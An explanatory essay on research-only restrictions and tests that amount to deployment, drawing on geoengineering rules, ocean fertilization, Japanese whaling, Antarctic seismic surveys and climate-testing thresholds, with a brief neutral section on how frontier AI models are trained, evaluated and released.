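# Research-only restrictions and tests that amount to deployment

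## What research-only restrictions permit and forbid

A research-only restriction permits research on a technology but forbids or suspends its deployment. Deployment means using the technology for its practical effect, or making it available to others for such use. Governments have written such rules for whaling, genetically modified crops, the editing of human embryos and proposals to alter the climate. These rules work only if someone can tell a test from a use. Often that is easy, as when a chemist measures how fast a droplet evaporates in a flask, which has no effect on the Earth's temperature. It is harder when a test closely resembles use, because calling it research then does little to show whether the rule should permit it.

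### The 2010 decision on geoengineering

In October 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, a United Nations treaty on protecting species and ecosystems, adopted decision X/33. Its paragraph 8(w) concerns geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale. The term covers both removing carbon dioxide from the air and solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight away from the Earth, chiefly by putting aerosols (fine particles) into the stratosphere. According to the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, the paragraph calls on governments to ensure that no geoengineering activity that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis to justify it and appropriate consideration of the risks. The parties tied this to the absence of effective global regulation, so a working international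 regime would remove part of the reason for the ban. The paragraph is in effect a moratorium, a suspension until stated conditions are met, although it does not use the word.

The parties exempted only small-scale scientific studies that are done in a controlled setting, are needed to gather specific scientific data, and begin after a thorough assessment of their environmental impacts.

The 2010 text sets no numerical limit for "small scale". Scale might refer to the area, the quantity of material, the duration or the size of the climatic effect, and an experiment that uses little material can still run for years over a wide area. Researchers have since proposed numerical ceilings, but the text leaves the judgement to whichever government is considering the experiment.

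A "controlled setting" could be a sealed chamber or a stretch of open sky where scientists control the release and monitor what follows. The parties added that the study must accord with Article 3 of the Convention, which affirms each state's right to exploit its own resources and makes it responsible for preventing environmental damage beyond its borders. That requirement would be unnecessary if experiments had to take place in sealed chambers, so the looser reading seems better. The condition probably concerns where the effects fall more than whether the experiment is physically enclosed.

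The need for specific data excludes a release staged for publicity, or one that repeats a measurement scientists already have. It does not exclude a test because of what the data are for. For example, engineers might want to know whether a nozzle produces particles of the right size at an altitude of 20 kilometres. That question is specific and has a measurable answer, and the operator of a fleet of spraying aircraft would want to know the same thing. Such an experiment is a deployment-relevant test, meaning one whose result someone needs in order to decide on, design or improve deployment. Paragraph 8(w) does not exclude deployment-relevant tests as such, and they may go ahead if they meet the four conditions.

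The requirement for prior assessment is procedural. The paragraph does not specify who must carry out the assessment or at what level of expected harm a study must stop, so a government could find a serious risk and authorise the experiment anyway without breaking this condition.

The parties' 2008 decision on ocean fertilization was stricter than the 2010 exception. Ocean fertilization is the practice of adding nutrients such as iron to seawater so that algae grow and take up carbon. ETC Group (2024), a campaign organisation opposed to geoengineering, reproduces the 2008 decision's research exception, which confined studies to coastal waters and barred their use for "generating and selling carbon offsets or any other commercial purposes". The 2010 exception doesn't explicitly include either limit. But under paragraph 8(w), governments are to act consistently with the 2008 decision, and the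 next paragraph refers ocean fertilization back to it, so the commercial bar still covers ocean fertilization. It is much less clear whether the bar also covers a company that sprays aerosols and sells credits for the cooling.

The rule also applies only to activities that may affect biodiversity, and a footnote defines geoengineering as technologies that reduce sunlight or increase carbon uptake "on a large scale". The footnote excludes the capture of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the atmosphere. Umweltbundesamt (2019), the German Environment Agency, concludes that the smallest experiments generally fall outside the rule. On that reading, a balloon carrying a few hundred grams of sulphur may need no exception, a modest field trial needs one, and anything larger has to wait.

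### How binding the decision is

The usual label for paragraph 8(w), "moratorium", overstates its legal force. Paragraph 8 opens by inviting governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to consider its guidance, and a document of the Convention on Biological Diversity's scientific advisory body likewise introduces 8(w) as "guidance". Such an invitation creates no obligation that one state could enforce against another and no penalty for a laboratory or company, so a government that wants a binding rule has to write one into its own law.

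The parties nevertheless reaffirmed the paragraph in 2012, noting that no single geoengineering approach met basic criteria for effectiveness, safety and affordability. They also noted that they had no common understanding of where global controls should be placed, so no institution was working towards one of the conditions for ending the suspension. They reaffirmed the paragraph again at their sixteenth meeting, in November 2024. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024) records that they urged parties, and encouraged other governments, "to ensure their implementation". ETC Group (2024) reads this as a step beyond the 2010 text. That is a fair reading, since urging is stronger than inviting, but neither is binding.

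The parties met again in October 2026, in Yerevan, and approved all the major negotiating texts, according to Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026). A week later HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition that campaigns against geoengineering, still called on governments to uphold a "repeatedly reaffirmed de facto moratorium". The phrase shows how opponents of geoengineering regard the rule, but it is not evidence of what governments do.

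There is little information on that second point. The secretariat asked governments in 2013 and again in 2015 to report the measures they had taken under 8(w). In a 2016 decision, reproduced on the United Nations environmental treaty portal InforMEA, the parties noted that "very few" had answered. They repeated the request in 2024. A government that interprets the research exception broadly, or ignores the paragraph, is therefore unlikely to be challenged through the treaty.

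### Learning before deciding

The 2010 decision shows why many regulators do not want to avoid the whole problem by banning research as well. The suspension lasts until there is an adequate scientific basis for geoengineering, and somebody has to produce that basis or show that none exists. More generally, a regulator who permits a new technology at once may learn of its harms from the people who suffer them. One who forbids even research has to refuse the technology without knowing its effects, and may later have to decide in an emergency with no better information. A research-only restriction keeps the decision open while evidence comes in. The United Nations Environment Programme reasoned this way in a May 2026 working paper, which found solar geoengineering not currently viable as a response to climate change but described continued research under globally coordinated oversight as prudent.

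The more a test resembles use, the more it usually helps people decide about use. Scientists can learn from a small release of aerosol how particles clump together and react with the surrounding air, but not what a permanent layer would do to the monsoon. Rainfall varies a good deal from year to year, so to detect a change they would need cooling strong, widespread and long-lasting enough for its effect to stand out from that variation, and an experiment on that scale would already be cooling the planet.

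A group of legal, social and natural scientists argues that any programme capable of supplying the missing evidence would impose the risks it was meant to assess. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarises their article, whose lead author is the lawyer Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh. Precaution ordinarily means holding an activity back until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. If nobody can obtain that evidence safely, they conclude, the activity must not go ahead. They would therefore forbid the development of solar geoengineering, including outdoor experiments and deployment, but leave atmospheric and climate research in general unrestricted. In effect, they would remove the 2010 rule's exception for outdoor studies and keep the rest.

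The ecologist Wolfgang Cramer says that no small-scale test can reveal what solar geoengineering would do to the climate system and the ecosystems that depend on it. This is convincing for the response of the whole climate, though large volcanic eruptions already provide some evidence about that response. Small tests can still inform the decision, because they can count against a proposal even where they could never vindicate it. If a candidate particle destroyed ozone quickly in a local release, regulators could drop it without waiting for a planetary trial.

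The group also argues that some of the problems are not gaps in knowledge that better experiments could fill. No aerosol release can settle who would have the power to decide for everyone, or whether one generation may bind later ones to an intervention whose abrupt end would bring a sharp rebound in warming. This seems right, and it reveals a problem with exceptions for small studies. Small outdoor tests are most useful for questions that are largely about engineering, such as nozzles, particle sizes and delivery. If a rule admits only small tests, knowledge of how to deploy may therefore grow faster than knowledge of whether to deploy.

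### When a test amounts to deployment

Critics of an experiment often say that it is "really" deployment. They can mean different things by this, and a rule that addresses one may do nothing about the others.

People who say a test amounts to deployment may mean that it has the same physical effects as deployment. An aerosol trial large enough to cause a measurable change in global temperature would be an example, since people would live with the changed climate whatever the organisers called the trial. The scientists' intentions don't affect whether a test counts as deployment in this sense.

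They may instead mean that the test yields the practical benefit of use. A company that fertilizes a patch of ocean as an experiment and sells offsets for the carbon gets the same benefit as it would from deployment, even if the patch is small and the ecological effect slight. The parties had this case in mind when they barred commercial purposes in 2008. A limit on size would not prevent this, because an operator can earn money from many small releases as well as from one large one.

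An activity labelled as a test is de facto deployment if it has the effects of deployment or yields its benefits. Critics also use the charge more loosely, to mean that a test makes later deployment hard to refuse. For example, a government might fund a ten-year trial programme that buys the aircraft, trains the crews and employs the scientists who will later advise on whether to go ahead. Critics could make this looser charge even if no single flight measurably affected the climate or made anyone money. It is much harder to establish in advance than a claim about tonnes of sulphur or sales of credits, because it depends on what institutions and politicians will do later.

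A test can be relevant to deployment without amounting to de facto deployment. A nozzle test in a sealed chamber, for example, may be indispensable to a future operator yet have no outside effect and bring in no revenue. Conversely, a badly designed ocean experiment can alter an ecosystem without teaching anyone anything. Paragraph 8(w) mainly addresses physical effects, through its conditions on scale, setting and prior assessment. Its data requirement gives regulators a limited basis for restricting experiments run for profit, but it has no condition that addresses tests that build momentum towards deployment.

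### How developers make and check a frontier AI model

AI developers also distinguish research and testing from release, but these stages overlap. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several laws identify these models by the amount of computation used in training, the process that produces the model.

Developing a language model begins with pretraining. The developer gathers a very large body of text and other data and sets up a neural network, which is in effect a formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The network predicts the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragments more probable. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this process for weeks or months. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it does not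 reliably follow instructions.

Later stages of training include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or program scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights towards higher scores. The task may be a mathematics problem with a known answer, or a job that involves running commands on a computer or using a web browser. Developers normally confine such jobs to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, because the model could otherwise affect systems outside the laboratory during training.

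An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of biology questions or a simulated network to break into. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model cause or assist harm, such as by coaxing it to explain how to build a weapon. Developers do much of this work to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. They also test unfinished versions and use the results to guide the rest of training.

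A finished or nearly finished model then reaches users, often in steps. The developer's staff first use the model internally for real work, which can include writing the software for its successor. In a limited release, selected outside users get access. In a general release, the public gets access, either through a service that the developer can still change or withdraw, or through weights that anyone can download and nobody can recall. Internal use already counts as deployment under the definition given at the start, because the staff want the model's practical effect, but AI laws differ on when deployment begins.

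AI also differs from geoengineering in that the system being tested can be ready for full use when the test ends. A small aerosol release disperses, and anyone who wants to cool the planet afterwards still has to build the fleet. A trained model stays on the developer's servers, and customers can use the same weights on the day evaluators test them.

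## Rules that ask whether the purpose is scientific

The most direct research-only restriction permits an activity when the people doing it want knowledge and forbids it when they want something else, such as whale meat, oil or carbon credits. Regulators cannot observe a purpose, so they have to infer it from what applicants propose, what they then do, and who makes money from it. International rules on ocean fertilization, whaling and Antarctic minerals all depend on this inference, but they differ greatly in how much they help regulators make it.

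### How the London Protocol defines legitimate research

The London Convention of 1972 and the London Protocol of 1996 are treaties against dumping waste at sea. In 2008 their parties agreed that the treaties cover ocean fertilization. Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025; mCDR is marine carbon dioxide removal) explains that the parties distinguished research from deployment. Research that meets certain requirements may fall outside the definition of dumping, but governments should treat deployment as dumping and not allow it.

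The exception was for "legitimate scientific research", a term that *Ocean Fertilization* (2010), an advisory paper from that spring, described as still undefined. In October 2010 the parties adopted an assessment framework to help regulators judge proposals one at a time. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, hosts the parties' meetings. IMO's *Assessment Framework* stresses that the framework has no threshold, so small experiments need assessment just as large ones do.

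In 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment that would make this approach legally binding. The *2013 Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* (2013) forbids governments from letting anyone place matter in the sea for a listed kind of marine geoengineering unless the list provides for permits. The only listed kind is ocean fertilization, defined as any activity undertaken with the "principal intention" of stimulating the growth of algae and other organisms at the base of the food chain. A government may consider a permit only if it assesses the project as legitimate scientific research.

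An annex sets out the requirements for such research. The project must address questions whose answers will add to scientific knowledge, and the applicants must justify its scale, duration and location and explain why other methods could not reasonably produce the same results. They must describe their methods in enough detail for other scientists to review them, and submit to that review at appropriate stages. They must commit to publishing in peer-reviewed journals and include a plan for releasing the data by a stated time. They must also have funding for the whole programme before they start.

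The remaining condition is that economic interests must not influence the design, conduct or outcome of the experiment, and nobody should make a financial gain "arising directly from the experiment or the outcomes". Under the annex, this does not rule out payment for services or future earnings from patented technology. A company could therefore test its own patented iron compound at sea, publish everything, sell no credits, and still hope to profit from licences later.

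The annex lists a technique's "potential efficacy for geoengineering purposes" among the things that scientists may need to study, so the amendment permits tests that are relevant to deployment. But it stops people from collecting the benefit of deployment while they are still experimenting. For experiments with the physical effects of deployment, the annex relies on a separate environmental assessment. If a regulator lacks the information to determine the likely effects, the project cannot proceed.

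Under these criteria, a regulator can check whether a project has sold credits or sent its methods out for review, instead of judging anyone's sincerity. But the criteria are less firm than they look, because the text introduces them as "considerations" and states only that there "should" be no direct financial gain.

The amendment is also not in force thirteen years after its adoption, according to the *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) from OSPAR, the body through which European governments protect the north-east Atlantic. It needs acceptance by two thirds of the Protocol's parties, or 37 of the 55 counted by IMO (2024), and nine have accepted it. IMO says the 2008 and 2010 resolutions continue to apply in the meantime. In 2025 the parties drew up a work plan, published by IMO, to attract more acceptances. Some governments have acted through national law. Germany forbids all marine geoengineering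 except ocean fertilization for research, and the Netherlands applies the parties' assessment frameworks through its own planning legislation.

The amendment, which is not yet in force, would restrict only the activities on its list and leave the rest to the Protocol's ordinary rules on dumping. Some descriptions overstate its scope. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* describes the list as one of authorised methods, which would mean that everything unlisted is forbidden. Fuhr (2017), in *Governance for a Ban on Geoengineering*, described the parties as having prohibited marine geoengineering. A reader with a background in the law replied, correctly on the wording, that they had created a permit system for one technique and left the others open.

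The parties have since begun to fill this gap with guidance. PortNews' *IMO adopts assessment frameworks for three marine geoengineering methods* (2026) reports that, at a meeting in London from 5 to 9 October 2026, they adopted assessment frameworks for research into ocean fertilization, the addition of alkaline substances to seawater, and the sinking of plant matter to store carbon. The frameworks require a legitimate scientific purpose, peer review and transparent reporting. La Prensa's *OMI establece nuevas reglas para evaluar proyectos de geoingeniería marina* (2026) notes that they are not a general authorisation for commercial projects. They help governments decide on proposals but do not add the two newer techniques to the amendment's list.

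### The Haida iron project

In 2012 a company funded by a Haida village spread about 100 tonnes of iron-rich dust over 10,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, west of British Columbia, an average of ten milligrams per square metre. Algae in that part of the ocean are short of iron, so a little can set off a large bloom. The organisers hoped the bloom would feed young salmon and restore a depleted fishery. They also hoped to earn carbon credits if some of the algae sank and took carbon with them.

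The project came a year before the amendment and apparently broke no international law. It is still a good test of the criteria because its organisers had several purposes.

They might first have argued that the amendment did not cover them, since they were trying to bring back fish. This argument would probably have failed, because the definition covers activities whose principal intention is to stimulate growth at the base of the food chain, and that growth was how the salmon were supposed to benefit. The definition excludes "conventional aquaculture", but scattering iron across the open ocean for wild fish is hard to describe as conventional.

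The project would then have failed as research. The organisers hoped to earn credits, a direct financial gain from the experiment. Their money came from people who expected practical benefits, not from a scientific funding body, so the project escaped the peer review that such bodies demand. Its measurements and controls were also inadequate. Without a good comparison between fertilized and unfertilized water, nobody could say with confidence how much of a later change in salmon numbers the iron had caused.

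How the ban on economic gain applies to the salmon is less clear. Read strictly, it would disqualify the project even if the organisers had given up the credits, because a fishing village gains when more fish come back. On that reading, a community could never sponsor research into its own livelihood. A regulator would probably want to treat a sale of credits differently from a better catch some years later, but the annex contains no rule for doing so.

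The organisers might have got a permit to put the same iron in the same water if they had dropped the credits, hired oceanographers, submitted the plan for review and promised to publish. The scientific purpose would not have made the bloom smaller, so protection of the ecosystem has to come from the environmental assessment.

The commercial incentive has grown since 2012. OSPAR's report cites a German Environment Agency study that found more than fifty marine carbon removal start-ups worldwide by 2025. The study also found that many activities blurred research and deployment, and that companies were already marketing or pre-selling credits. A company that has pre-sold credits has a reason to report that its trial removed carbon, even if the measurements don't show it. A ban on direct gain is a sensible response, but much of the recent growth is in alkalinity and biomass sinking, which are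 not on the amendment's list. The amendment also covers only matter placed from vessels, aircraft or structures at sea. In Cornwall, Planetary Technologies tested an alkaline material through existing wastewater infrastructure on the coast. A discharge from land like this seems to fall outside the amendment, whatever its purpose.

### The judgment on Japanese whaling

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, signed in 1946, has a much looser exception. Article VIII lets a government issue permits to its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and decide how many they may kill. When the convention's commission set commercial catch limits at zero in the 1980s, Japan kept hunting in the Antarctic under Article VIII. A ban on financial gain would not work here, because the same article requires permit holders to process the whales they kill as far as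 practicable. Meat from the research hunt was sold lawfully.

In 2010, Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over JARPA II, Japan's second Antarctic research whaling programme, which had begun in 2005. Australia argued that the programme was a large commercial hunt disguised as research, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2014).

In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice asked whether the whaling programme involved scientific research and whether the killing was "for purposes of" that research. It applied an objective test to the second question, examining whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. Because governments often have several motives for one policy, evidence that some officials cared about the whaling industry would not be enough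 to condemn the programme. Such motives could not help justify it either, so the research aims alone had to account for the number of whales killed.

Japan satisfied the judges on the first question fairly easily. Australia had proposed a definition of scientific research that included achievable objectives, appropriate methods and peer review. The judges declined to adopt it and offered none of their own. JARPA II collected data systematically to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and model competition between whale species, among other aims. The judges accepted that its activities could broadly count as scientific research.

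The programme failed on the second question, in large part because its catches fell far short of its targets. Once fully under way, JARPA II was to take about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each season. Whalers killed about 3,600 minkes over the first eight seasons, a little over half the planned number. They killed no humpbacks, and only 18 fin whales in the first seven seasons.

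These shortfalls mattered because Japan had justified the size of the hunt by the need to study the three species together. Modelling how whales compete for food requires data on each competing species, and the programme was collecting hardly any on two of them. Japan did not revise its objectives or its minke target. It blamed protesters for part of the shortfall and said that smaller catches could still give useful results. The second argument weakened Japan's case, because it was evidence that the target had been higher than the science required.

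The judges also looked at how Japan had set its catch targets. The minke target was about twice that of the previous programme, although the two programmes had similar aims, and Japan started the second before the scientific review of the first was complete. The judges saw little sign that its planners had seriously considered whether non-lethal methods, or killing fewer whales, would be enough. The fin and humpback samples were too small to yield all the information that the plan called for, and the reasoning behind the minke sample was hard to follow. The programme had no end date and had produced little published research. Japan pointed to two peer-reviewed papers, which together used data from nine minke whales and did not address the programme's objectives.

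The judges found Japan in breach by twelve votes to four. *Whaling in the Antarctic*, a summary by the environmental law network ELAW, quotes the central finding that "the evidence does not establish" that the programme's design and implementation were reasonable. Australia did not have to prove that the hunt was really commercial, because once the programme fell outside Article VIII, the ordinary prohibitions applied by default.

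The judges made no finding that Japan's whaling programme as a whole was a pretence, though press accounts often missed this. UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) reported that the court had found Japan ran the programme for logistical and political reasons rather than for science. The judges mentioned such reasons only to explain the tiny catches of fin and humpback whales. Japan had held off from catching humpbacks for diplomatic reasons, and its factory ship had trouble handling whales as large as fin whales.

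The International Court of Justice ordered Japan to revoke its existing JARPA II permits and to issue no more under that programme (Koh 2014, *ICJ Rules in Case Concerning Whaling in the Antarctic*). The order did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific, and Japan could whale again if it met the whaling convention's requirements (Payne 2014, *Australia v. Japan*).

Japan complied and sent no whalers to the Antarctic for the 2014–15 season. It then drew up a new research programme with a target of 333 minke whales a year for twelve years and no fin whales or humpbacks. In 2015 an expert panel of the whaling commission concluded that Japan had not shown that it needed to kill whales for the programme. The hunt still went ahead that December, and whalers took the full 333 in each of four seasons. The new target was well under half the old one, but it exceeded the actual catch in each of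 the last four seasons of JARPA II. Shortly before the ships sailed, Japan changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about living resources of the sea.

In 2019 Japan left the convention, ended its Antarctic hunt, and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters, no longer calling it research. The judgment contributed to this by making the research exception more troublesome to use, although it is hard to say how much. Falling demand for whale meat and years of deadlock in the commission also contributed.

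### Antarctic minerals and the Russian surveys

The environmental protocol to the Antarctic Treaty, signed in 1991, uses the same test with even less explanation. Article 7 prohibits any activity relating to mineral resources "other than scientific research". It gives no criteria for distinguishing mineral research from prospecting.

Rules that ask whether the purpose is scientific are hard to apply to seismic surveys. A ship tows air guns that send pulses of sound into the seabed, and a long cable of sensors records the echoes from the layers below. Geologists use the resulting profiles to work out how continents broke apart and how ice sheets advanced and retreated. Oil companies use the same kind of profile to find thick sediments where oil and gas may have collected.

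Russian ships have surveyed the Antarctic seas in this way for decades. In February 2020, the state geological company Rosgeo described a new survey off Queen Maud Land as an assessment of the area's oil and gas prospects, and estimated the potential hydrocarbons of the Antarctic seas at some 70 billion tonnes. British newspapers reported in May 2024 that Russia had found 511 billion barrels of oil, but this seems to be Rosgeo's estimate of what the sediments might hold, converted into barrels, and not a discovery.

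Critics say this is prospecting. Klaus Dodds, a specialist in polar geopolitics, told a committee of the British parliament in 2024 that Russia's collection of seismic data could be a precursor to extraction. The best evidence for this view is that Rosgeo has told the public it is assessing oil prospects, which makes it harder for the Russian government to call the work pure geology.

Russia says that the surveys are scientific research, which Article 7 expressly allows, and that it remains committed to the ban on mining. A British minister told the same committee that Russia had repeatedly given the treaty parties this assurance. Russia also joined the other parties in reaffirming the ban in 2016. Its case is stronger than the headlines suggested, because Article 7 doesn't exclude any topic from research, other countries have run seismic surveys in the same seas, and how much oil lies under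 a seabed is a genuine question in the earth sciences.

This dispute would be harder to settle by the method that worked for whaling. In the Antarctic hunt, good research and profit called for different numbers of whales, since a scientist needs a sample and a whaler wants as many animals as he can sell. A first regional survey has much the same design whether the client is a university or an oil company, because both want long lines across an unmapped basin. The designs would differ later, when a closely spaced grid over one promising structure, or a deep well into it, would be hard to explain as a study of the continent's history.

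Publishing data is another possible sign. Parties to the Antarctic Treaty are meant to share scientific results freely, and since the early 1990s they have kept a common library to which survey teams are meant to submit seismic data within a few years. Someone prospecting for profit would normally want to keep the data private, so Russia's account is more credible if it deposits its data on time and in full. But open data are as useful to a future driller as secret data, so publication shows only that the surveyors are not seeking an exclusive advantage.

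Mistakes about purpose do less harm here than in whaling, because a survey ship brings back measurements rather than meat, and nobody can sell Antarctic oil while the ban on extraction holds. The surveys are at most deployment-relevant tests. Critics worry that they leave one country better prepared if the ban ever weakens. From 2048 any of the treaty's decision-making parties can call a conference to review the protocol, although, contrary to a common assumption, the ban does not lapse then.

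### Hiding the purpose

In 2013, the law professor Edward Parson and the physicist David Keith, who was then developing his own stratospheric experiment, criticised controls based on purpose. They pointed out that a geoengineering experiment may disturb the environment less than a single aircraft flight, a fish farm or a sewage outfall. A rule that restricts only the experiment treats physically similar acts differently because of their purpose. Parson and Keith argued that such distinctions would be hard to enforce and would reward anyone who concealed an activity's purpose.

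The whaling case partly answers this. The judges had a published research plan, a table of catches and a list of papers, so they could ask whether the numbers made sense for the aims Japan had declared. They did not have to establish what Japanese officials secretly wanted. To deceive a court that works this way, a government would have to run the programme as a scientist would, with a defensible sample and actual results, and that would remove much of the benefit of the deception.

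This reply works against people who present deployment as research. Parson and Keith were more concerned with researchers who present geoengineering as something else. Someone testing cloud-brightening sprays near a port could call the work a study of air pollution, and someone fertilizing a bay could call it aquaculture. Neither would apply for a permit, so no regulator would compare the design with the stated aim. Japan could be challenged because it had claimed the research exception and published a plan to support the claim.

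Regulators can make a purpose test harder to evade by also restricting the activity when it isn't research. A whaler without a research permit gains nothing by denying that he is a scientist, because whaling for other purposes is forbidden too. But someone releasing a few kilograms of salt spray has a strong reason to deny a scientific purpose, because most countries hardly regulate the release if it has no connection with the climate. A purpose test is therefore much safer as an exception to a broad prohibition than as the trigger for a special restriction.

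Applicants can also tailor their objectives to pass a test of reasonableness. The judges measured JARPA II against its own objectives, so the next applicant has a reason to choose ones that justify what they already want to do. A broad aim, such as monitoring a whole ecosystem indefinitely, can support a large programme with no natural end. Japan's later programme had a smaller and better documented sample, but whalers still killed over 1,300 whales under it. A developer seeking an exemption for AI safety research could likewise word its aim to suit the model it already planned to build.

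Another weakness of these rules is that evidence about purpose can emerge too late. Some of the strongest evidence against JARPA II, the gap between planned and actual catches and the lack of relevant papers, emerged only after the hunt had run for years. A regulator deciding on a permit beforehand would have seen a long, technical plan with plausible aims. She could have questioned the doubling of the minke sample, but she could not have known that no humpbacks would be caught. Permits that expire after a season or two, with renewal conditional on results, would reveal some of that evidence sooner. They would be little use for an experiment that might cause harm with a single release. For solar geoengineering, Parson and Keith preferred limits based on the size of the climatic effect, which an outsider can estimate without knowing the purpose of the experiment.

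## Limits on the size of a test

A size limit like the one Parson and Keith preferred needs a number, as do AI laws that classify models by training computation. The 2010 decision on geoengineering does not specify one. The number determines what scientists can learn while the rule is in force.

### Parson and Keith's two thresholds

In 2013 Parson and Keith proposed two thresholds for solar geoengineering, both expressed as radiative forcing, which is a change in the Earth's energy balance. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. To find the size of an experiment, a regulator multiplies the local forcing by the area it covers and the time it lasts, then averages the result over the whole globe and a full year.

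Tests above about 0.01 watts per square metre would be under a moratorium. Scientists would declare that tests this large serve no present scientific purpose and promise not to carry them out. Governments would promise not to conduct, fund or allow them. Parson and Keith didn't want a permanent ban, because they thought the world might one day need geoengineering. But the moratorium had to be long and firm enough to reassure people that small experiments would not turn into deployment without scrutiny.

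Parson and Keith proposed that governments let valuable research go ahead below about 0.000001 watts. They saw no reason to regulate such small experiments heavily, but researchers would still have to announce their plans in a public registry, publish their results in full, and follow consistent environmental and safety rules wherever they worked. Both figures were illustrative, and Parson and Keith expected governments to negotiate the details.

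Suppose that researchers brighten the clouds over 10,000 square kilometres of ocean to reflect an extra watt per square metre. The Earth's surface covers about 510 million square kilometres, so if they keep this up for a year, the global average is about 0.00002 watts per square metre. That is twenty times the lower threshold and one five-hundredth of the upper one. If they stop after a week, the annual average is about 0.0000004 watts per square metre, which is within the permitted range. They would cross the lower threshold after about two and a half weeks. To reach the moratorium at this intensity, they would have to brighten one hundredth of the Earth's surface for a year.

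The year-long version falls between the thresholds, which differ by a factor of 10,000. Parson and Keith deliberately proposed nothing for this range. They thought rules were most urgent, and easiest to agree on, for very large and very small experiments. They also expected few scientists to try medium-sized experiments, because they would gain little by moving up from small ones.

### Robock's case against small tests

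In 2010 the climate scientist Alan Robock and three colleagues argued that nobody can test stratospheric aerosol injection without full-scale implementation. They accepted that engineers could fly aircraft or balloons into the stratosphere, try out nozzles, and watch particles form over the first minutes or hours. But they gave two reasons why such trials could not show how well a deployment would work or what effects it would have.

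A small test cannot measure how droplets would grow during a deployment. Sulphur dioxide released in the stratosphere gradually turns into sulphuric acid, which forms tiny droplets that reflect sunlight. An experiment would normally release the gas into fairly clean air. In a deployment, aircraft would keep returning to air that already held droplets, and the new sulphur would make those droplets larger. Larger droplets cool the Earth less effectively, so the operators would have to inject more sulphur for the same cooling. To measure this effect, scientists would need to inject the gas into an established cloud of droplets, which they could not confine to one place because winds would spread it.

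The other reason is that the effect of a small injection would be lost in the natural variation of temperature and rainfall from year to year.

Robock and his colleagues supported this with evidence from volcanoes. In 1991 Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The planet cooled by about half a degree Celsius the following year, the Asian monsoon weakened greatly, and instruments detected a loss of ozone. Kasatochi released 1.5 million tonnes in 2008 and Sarychev about 2 million in 2009, but scientists could not measure a climate response to either. The response to a single planeload would certainly be too small to measure as well.

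One study concluded that a test would produce a visible climate response only if it injected about as much sulfur dioxide as a Pinatubo eruption every four years, or 5 million tonnes a year, for a decade. According to climate models, offsetting global warming over the next few decades would take about the same amount, so the test would amount to deployment. In the same simulations, summer rainfall fell in Africa and Asia, which could affect the food and water of more than two billion people.

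Opponents of geoengineering still rely on this argument. Mary Church repeats it for the Center for International Environmental Law in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (2026).

The volcanic evidence is less decisive than it looks because an eruption is a single event, and most of its aerosol falls out within a year or two. An experimenter can repeat an injection on a chosen schedule, which can reveal a signal that would be undetectable in any one year.

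### Finding a small signal in the weather

MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues (2011), in *Can we test geoengineering?*, worked out how much repetition could help. In their hypothetical test, an experimenter raises and lowers the forcing in a regular cycle, then looks for changes in temperature or rainfall that follow the same cycle. Most natural variation does not follow that cycle, so it averages out if the test runs long enough.

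They used HadCM3L, a climate model from the British Met Office that simulates the atmosphere and the ocean together, and dimmed the model's Sun instead of simulating aerosols. In twelve simulations of 500 years each, sunlight rose and fell in cycles lasting between 2 and 64 years, with a maximum change of 0.5, 1 or 2 per cent. After discarding the first 50 years of each simulation, they defined the signal as the part of the temperature and rainfall record that moved with the cycle. They measured the noise, meaning the natural variability, from simulations with constant sunlight, and found it similar to the variability in real climate records.

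From these results they derived a formula for how accurately a test would measure the climate's response:

error = 1 / (s × u × √N)

The error is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the response, so an error of 0.25 means the estimate is accurate to about 25 per cent. N is the length of the test in years, and u is the peak of the varying forcing, in watts per square metre. The signal-to-noise ratio for one year of testing at 1 watt per square metre is s, which depends on what the experimenter measures. In this model it is about 0.83 for global average temperature, 0.66 for rainfall over all land, and 0.27 for rainfall over India.

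Because N is under a square root, an experimenter who halves the forcing has to run the test for four times as long. A lower signal-to-noise ratio lengthens the test in the same way. The ratio for Indian rainfall is about a third of the ratio for global temperature, so equal accuracy takes more than nine times as long.

A test with a forcing of 1 watt would need about 20 years to measure the global temperature response to within 25 per cent. Measuring the response of Indian rainfall to within even 50 per cent would take about 50 years. A test of this size is already a very large intervention, at more than a quarter of the forcing needed to offset a doubling of carbon dioxide.

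Experimenters could get a cruder answer sooner. MacMynowski and colleagues calculated that a decade of testing at 0.4 watts could put an upper limit on the transient climate response, which is roughly how much the Earth warms by the time carbon dioxide, rising by 1 per cent a year, has doubled. The test could show with 90 per cent confidence that this response was at most 1.5°C above the measured value. They valued such a limit because the worst risks come from a climate that is much more sensitive than scientists expect. But the limit is loose, because the 1.5°C margin is three quarters as wide as the whole range that scientists then considered very likely, which ran from 1 to 3°C.

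Short tests also have a more basic weakness, because the climate responds differently to brief and lasting changes. Land cools faster than the ocean, and the temperature contrast between them drives the monsoon. In the model, Indian rainfall changed up to seven times more per degree of global cooling in a two-year cycle than under a slow, sustained change. A government that relied on a short test might therefore greatly overestimate how much lasting cooling would damage the monsoon. The experimenters would learn about clouds, snow and water vapour, which respond within a few years, but not about slow changes in ocean circulation.

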